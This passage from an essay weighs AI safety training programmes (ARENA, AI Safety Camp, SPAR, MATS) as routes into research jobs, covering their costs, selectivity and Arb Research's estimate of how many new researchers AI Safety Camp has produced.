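James Hindmarch, who led ARENA 8.0, replied that week-long projects were worth running, but as a separate programme. He argued that many programmes already offer research while fewer teach skills, and that beginners would need at least as much help with a project as with an exercise. He also doubted that many people would qualify, because people generally struggle to get through the materials alone. In unpublished work, ARENA had looked at applicants close to its cut-off and found that attending made a difference, though Hindmarch conceded that having ARENA on a CV might explain this.

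Lester, who has worked on admissions and evaluation for ARBOx, also saw research projects as a next step. In ARBOx's surveys, participants rated its help with technical skills at 9.15 out of 10, much higher than they rated its value as a signal to others. Lester thought much of the benefit was confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which are hard to get from studying the exercises alone.

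For people with jobs, Hindmarch's point about applicants seems stronger. A commenter calculated that someone who did one set of exercises every two weeks would need most of a year just to qualify for the proposed course. The proposer replied that people can skim many of the sets and still get most of the value, which is probably true for those who already do research. An engineer new to machine learning is better off doing something like TARA, which has a few months of exercises followed by a three-week project, before applying to research programmes such as SPAR or MATS.

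AI coding tools are another reason to start the project sooner, because employers can now learn very little from completed exercises. The tools also make studying alone easier, because a learner who is stuck can ask for an explanation instead of waiting for a teaching assistant. The risk is that the learner asks for the answer instead. ARENA's participants seem to want help with this, since lessons on working with coding agents were among their most frequent requests in 2026.

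A commenter on the 2025 guide suggested having an AI tool write the plotting and logging code, then checking the result. This saves hours without losing much. The attention mechanism is still worth writing by hand, because someone who has never written it will find it harder to notice when an agent gets it wrong.

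## Do part-time research projects lead to research jobs?

ARENA's exercises have known answers and TARA's project lasts three weeks, so neither gives much practice at research that takes months and may not work. AI Safety Camp offers that practice to people who want to keep their jobs. It has formed teams around research projects since 2018, and the teams have worked remotely since 2020. Some alumni now do research at well-known AI safety organisations, but many of them were already heading for such jobs. The best attempt to count the alumni who weren't already heading for these jobs covers camps held between 2020 and 2022.

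### How AI Safety Camp works

AI Safety Camp's 2026 edition, its 11th, had 27 public projects. According to the camp's *11th edition*, everyone on a team had to work 10 hours a week and join a weekly meeting, and teams planned the rest of their hours themselves. Projects ran for 14 weeks, from 12 January to 19 April, which comes to about 140 hours per person, compared with 25 for BlueDot's project sprint.

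AI Safety Camp took applications from project leads until 28 September 2025. Research leads needed to have finished a year of a PhD, a research internship or an earlier programme, though the organisers also considered other experience. Everyone who applied on time got a call with an organiser and could revise their plan. The organisers then judged whether the project's success would make the world safer, whether a remote team could do the work in three months, what harm it might cause, and whether the lead had the skill and the time.

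The camp's organizers don't try to pick the most promising research. Linda Linsefors, who helped run it until 2025, described her approach as "lets try everything", and said participants were adults who could judge the plans for themselves. Chris Leong, who has been both a participant and a lead, thought this expected too much of newcomers. People who can't yet judge a plan should probably show it to someone in the field before they apply.

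AI Safety Camp received 405 applications for the 32 projects in its 2025 edition, and each project's lead chose the team. If each project took five people, as in the previous year, about 40% of applicants got a place. ARENA accepted 5% or 6% of applicants to its latest intake.

Many projects don't require machine learning skills. In 2026, a project on the psychological risks of chatbots was open to entry-level researchers. One on markets for computing permits asked for some probability and Python, and one on public campaigns about AI preferred people who had run interviews. Erik Leklem joined the campaigns project from a US government career in national security. In a comment on AI Safety Camp's latest fundraiser, Leklem said the camp played a large part in the decision to leave government and work on AI safety full-time.

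Participants will probably be unpaid. When the camp called for leads in 2025, it had no money for stipends and hoped at most to pay people in low-income countries.

As of early December 2026, AI Safety Camp does not appear to have called for applications to a 12th edition. It spent the spring raising money for one, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations until 31 March. In April, a separate donation page showed $20,000 raised towards a $110,000 goal. Team applications for the 2026 edition had closed by early December 2025, so another January start looks unlikely.

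### From a proposal to a result

Sean Herrington was a team member in the 2025 edition of AI Safety Camp and led a project in 2026. In the published project proposal, Herrington argued that people disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe because they make different assumptions, often without stating them. The team would map those assumptions and look for the smallest set that leads to human extinction. Herrington expected to publish a post or a series of posts.

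Several members drafted their own maps, and the team also built one together, which a member described in *Are we locked into p(doom)*. The shared map started from the event "Dangerous AI occurs" and split into two branches. The branch on what AI models can do had about a dozen parts, while the branch on the outside world had only two, permissive government policy and continued development. Both were arguably certain already, so putting probabilities on them added little.

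Herrington's team finished its project. Herrington's post *We made a map of the doom debate* presents the result, an online tree of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Users set a probability for each path, see how much their overall estimate depends on each assumption, and compare their views with other people's. The post was the first of a planned series, much as described in the proposal. The project is decent evidence that Herrington can lead a remote team to a finished product. It would help a team member less in applying for research engineering jobs, because it doesn't involve experiments on AI models.

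Another 2026 proposal, by Justin Shenk, was to detect when a language model is planning over long periods. It seems to have led to a paper. In June, seven people in seven cities, with Shenk as last author, published *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026), a study of a small model. They offered the model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. When a deadline ruled out the larger sum, the model still chose it about half the time. They also found which layers of the network carry its preference between sooner and later rewards, and could shift that preference by changing the activity in those layers. All but one of the experiments could run on a high-end laptop, so a remote team could do most of this work without an office or a computing cluster.

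AI Safety Camp's 2025 projects had mixed results. They produced a workshop submission after six weeks of work on detecting deception, and a paper on how language models use punctuation. But one team got stuck training one of its tools, and a team of 23 reported only preliminary findings. An employer would struggle to tell what any one member of that larger team had done.

### SPAR as an alternative

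The temporal preference paper also lists the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) as an affiliation for three of its authors, including Shenk. SPAR is another part-time remote programme. A professional in the field mentors each project, and participants choose to work between 5 and 20 hours a week. The five-hour option may make it possible for someone with a demanding job to take part, though it comes to only 70 hours over 14 weeks.

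SPAR's larger advantage is probably its mentors. A camp lead's main duty is to run the project, and teaching the team is optional. Some leads are fairly new to the field. Tristan Williams, who led a camp project in 2024, doubted that SPAR would have accepted a mentor with so little experience, and saw the camp as a step towards programmes like SPAR. A publication that names SPAR is evidence that its participants can finish research, but doesn't show how many get jobs. Applicants could ask a prospective mentor what earlier participants went on to do.

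### How many researchers the camp has produced

In January 2024 Arb Research, a consultancy, published an assessment of AI Safety Camp. Its staff looked up 101 people who had taken part in camps 4 to 6, all of them online. Of these, 48 had published something on AI or AI safety, but many would have done so without the camp. Arb narrowed the group in two steps:

1. It kept people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, leaving out the camp project and any follow-up to it. That left 21 people, or 20.8%.
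2. It then looked for earlier research experience in AI or a related field, and removed people who had it. That left 8 people, or 7.9%, whose careers had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

The second step is sensible but crude. It excludes an experienced machine-learning researcher who would never have worked on safety without the camp, and counts a beginner who would have found another way in. Arb also had no comparison group, such as rejected applicants. Publications are an awkward measure for people in mid-career, because counting them misses an engineer who joins a safety team and never publishes, but includes a lawyer who writes one paper and goes back to practising law.

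Arb also surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies. Four people (16.7%) called the camp pivotal in starting alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. The 16.7% is probably too high for participants as a whole. If the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, the rate would be 4 of 249, or 1.6%.

Sam Holton, the main evaluator, estimated 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence. Eight people out of 101 is a small number, so even allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

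To get a cost per new researcher, Arb assumed 100 participants a year and used the lowest and highest budgets that the organisers had proposed:

| Yearly budget | Cost if 10% become researchers | Cost if 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The camp raised about $103,000 for its 2025 edition, which was closer to the lower budget. If the estimate above of roughly 160 team members is right, the same conversion rates would put the cost at between $6,400 and $13,000 per new researcher. Arb compared its figures with the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that pays people an average of $53,000 a year to train in AI safety. Even if every such grant produced a researcher, the camp would cost about the same or less per researcher.

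These sums leave out the participants' time. At 140 hours each, 100 people give 14,000 hours, or between 1,400 and 2,800 hours for each new researcher. That is roughly nine to eighteen months of full-time work, nearly all of it unpaid and much of it done by people who don't become researchers. Funders can reasonably ignore this time, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to give up their evenings for a project.

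### Objections to the assessment

The organisers commissioned the study from Arb, whose founders were both alumni of the camp. They list Arb among the organisations that grew out of conversations there, and one of its founders, Gavin Leech, was among the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, replied that Leech had stood back from the study and that Holton had no connection with the camp, but still advised readers to take the report with a grain of salt. The tracking data are more trustworthy than the survey because anyone can look up whether a person has published.

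A critic commenting on an AI Safety Camp funding appeal raised a different problem, arguing that a few researchers produce most of the field's valuable work, so the number of new researchers is a poor measure of how much good the camp does. Arb had decided not to judge the quality of anyone's research because it is so hard to assess. It did name some of the people it had in mind, such as Fabien Roger, who had gone on to Redwood Research and whom it considered typical of the eight. Roger is an impressive example, but Arb didn't publish a rating of the others.

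The critic also noticed that only two of the papers the organisers listed were from after 2021, one in a second-tier journal and the other at a workshop, although the most recent camp had 52 participants. An alumnus replied that the list had only eight papers in total, so output had never been high, even in the years that critics admired. Linsefors added that the list covered only work done directly in camp projects, and that most of the value came from what people learned and did later. Both replies seem fair, but they also mean that the papers can't show whether the recent camps are any good.

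Oliver Habryka's objection is harder to answer. He assessed the 2023 camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported earlier camps, and recommended against funding it. He found almost none of the research leads or their ideas exciting, and thought the leads were markedly weaker than in previous years. If he was right, later camps may have a lower conversion rate than camps 4 to 6. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Apollo Research who took part in the 2022 camp, disagreed. He gave €5,000 of his own money to keep the camp going, and said there was a good chance he would never have entered the field without it. Repeating Arb's tracking for the newer format would give better evidence than either man's impression, but nobody has done so.

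### The organisers' own counts

In early 2025 the organisers reported that alumni had taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organisations, and that camp projects had later received $1.4 million in grants.

The list of positions contains 29 jobs, 16 founders, and some internships and short posts, so the 43 probably includes most of the founders. About 400 people had taken part by the end of 2024, if Arb's figure of 249 covers the first eight camps and the 159 people in AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* were all new. The 43 positions would then equal about 11% of participants, and the 29 jobs about 7%. The organisers said these were only the positions they knew about, so the true share is probably higher.

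The organisers don't say when people got the jobs, how long they kept them, or how many already worked in the field when they joined the camp. Alumni founded Apollo Research and BlueDot, but the organisers name only three organisations as having grown out of conversations at the camp: Arb, AI Safety Support and AI Standards Lab. Ariel Gil, who works at AI Standards Lab, guessed that getting a full-time job in the field would have taken at least another year without the camp.

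Most of the grant money also went to just two projects, which received about $900,000 of the $1.4 million. Ellen leads one of them, which received $305,000. A typical team shouldn't expect its project to turn into a paid job.

### Why full-time fellows do better

Full-time fellowships offer much more support. For summer 2026, MATS advertised 12 weeks in Berkeley or London with a mentor, housing, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. For winter 2027, ERA is offering ten weeks in Cambridge, England, with a mentor, a desk and £10,000. At 40 hours a week, a MATS fellow does 480 hours of research, more than three times as much as a camp participant, and isn't tired from another job.

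MATS fellows probably get research jobs at a much higher rate than camp participants, but much of that difference would exist without either programme, because MATS tries to find the strongest applicants and the camp deliberately sets a lower bar. To use invented numbers, suppose 80 of 100 fellows get research jobs and 60 would have anyway, while 15 of 100 camp participants get them and 7 would have anyway. The fellowship's placement rate would be more than five times the camp's, but it would produce only two and a half times as many extra researchers (20 against 8). Arb looked for a real estimate of how many new researchers MATS produces and couldn't find one.

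Cost matters to funders too. Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in the 2021–22 camp, found MATS more useful but guessed that it cost about 50 times as much. Linsefors put the camp's cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant and guessed $50,000 for MATS, which makes MATS between 17 and 83 times as expensive. The $50,000 guess looks reasonable, since the 2026 MATS stipend and computing budget alone come to $27,000.

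None of this is a reason to choose the camp for someone who can get into MATS and take three months off. Linsefors herself recommends MATS to anyone who can get in. The camp is for people whom MATS would reject or who can't take the time off, and some of its participants have gone on to MATS.

### Working remotely

Hobbhahn thought the camp suited people who wanted to test their fit, because it is online, part-time and requires little commitment. The weekly meetings more than once led Leong to finish work that would otherwise have waited until the next day. One participant told the organisers that they regretted joining because they could have learned more doing something else.

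People on a remote team also make fewer contacts than people who share an office. Arb's median respondent had interacted with five people from the camp since it ended, and would have felt comfortable contacting about five. That helps someone who knew nobody in the field, but a fellow in Berkeley or London probably meets that many researchers in the first week.

Meeting in person doesn't guarantee a better programme, though. Ellen thought the third and fourth camps were the weakest. The third took place in a Spanish hotel while he was burned out, and the fourth had to move online at short notice when the pandemic began. Poor organisation seems to have mattered more than location in both.

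### What selectors make of a part-time project

Most of the evidence comes from applicants. In Arb's survey, 14 of 20 people had listed their camp work on later applications, and two of the 14 believed it had been crucial to getting grants or jobs in AI safety. Leong won a place on the ERA fellowship after leading a camp project and thought the project might have helped. Marcel Mir joined the 2024 camp just after finishing a law degree, worked on copyright rules for AI training data, and was later hired by the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels. Both accounts come from the camp's fundraising page, where people the camp hadn't helped had little reason to write.

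The camp itself gives formal credit for such work by accepting people as research leads if they have completed an earlier camp, just as it accepts people who have completed MATS. Employers are harder to satisfy because they value references from colleagues they know. A SPAR mentor who works in the field may be able to write such a reference, but a camp lead who is new to AI safety usually can't, however good the project was.

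This makes the choice of lead at least as important as the choice of topic. Applicants can look up what a lead has published and where the lead's former team members work now. They can also agree at the start on which part of the project will be theirs, and keep a public record of that work. Herrington's post credits all the other participants equally, and the temporal preference paper credits four of its seven authors equally. Equal credit is fair to volunteers, but each of them then has to explain to employers what they did.
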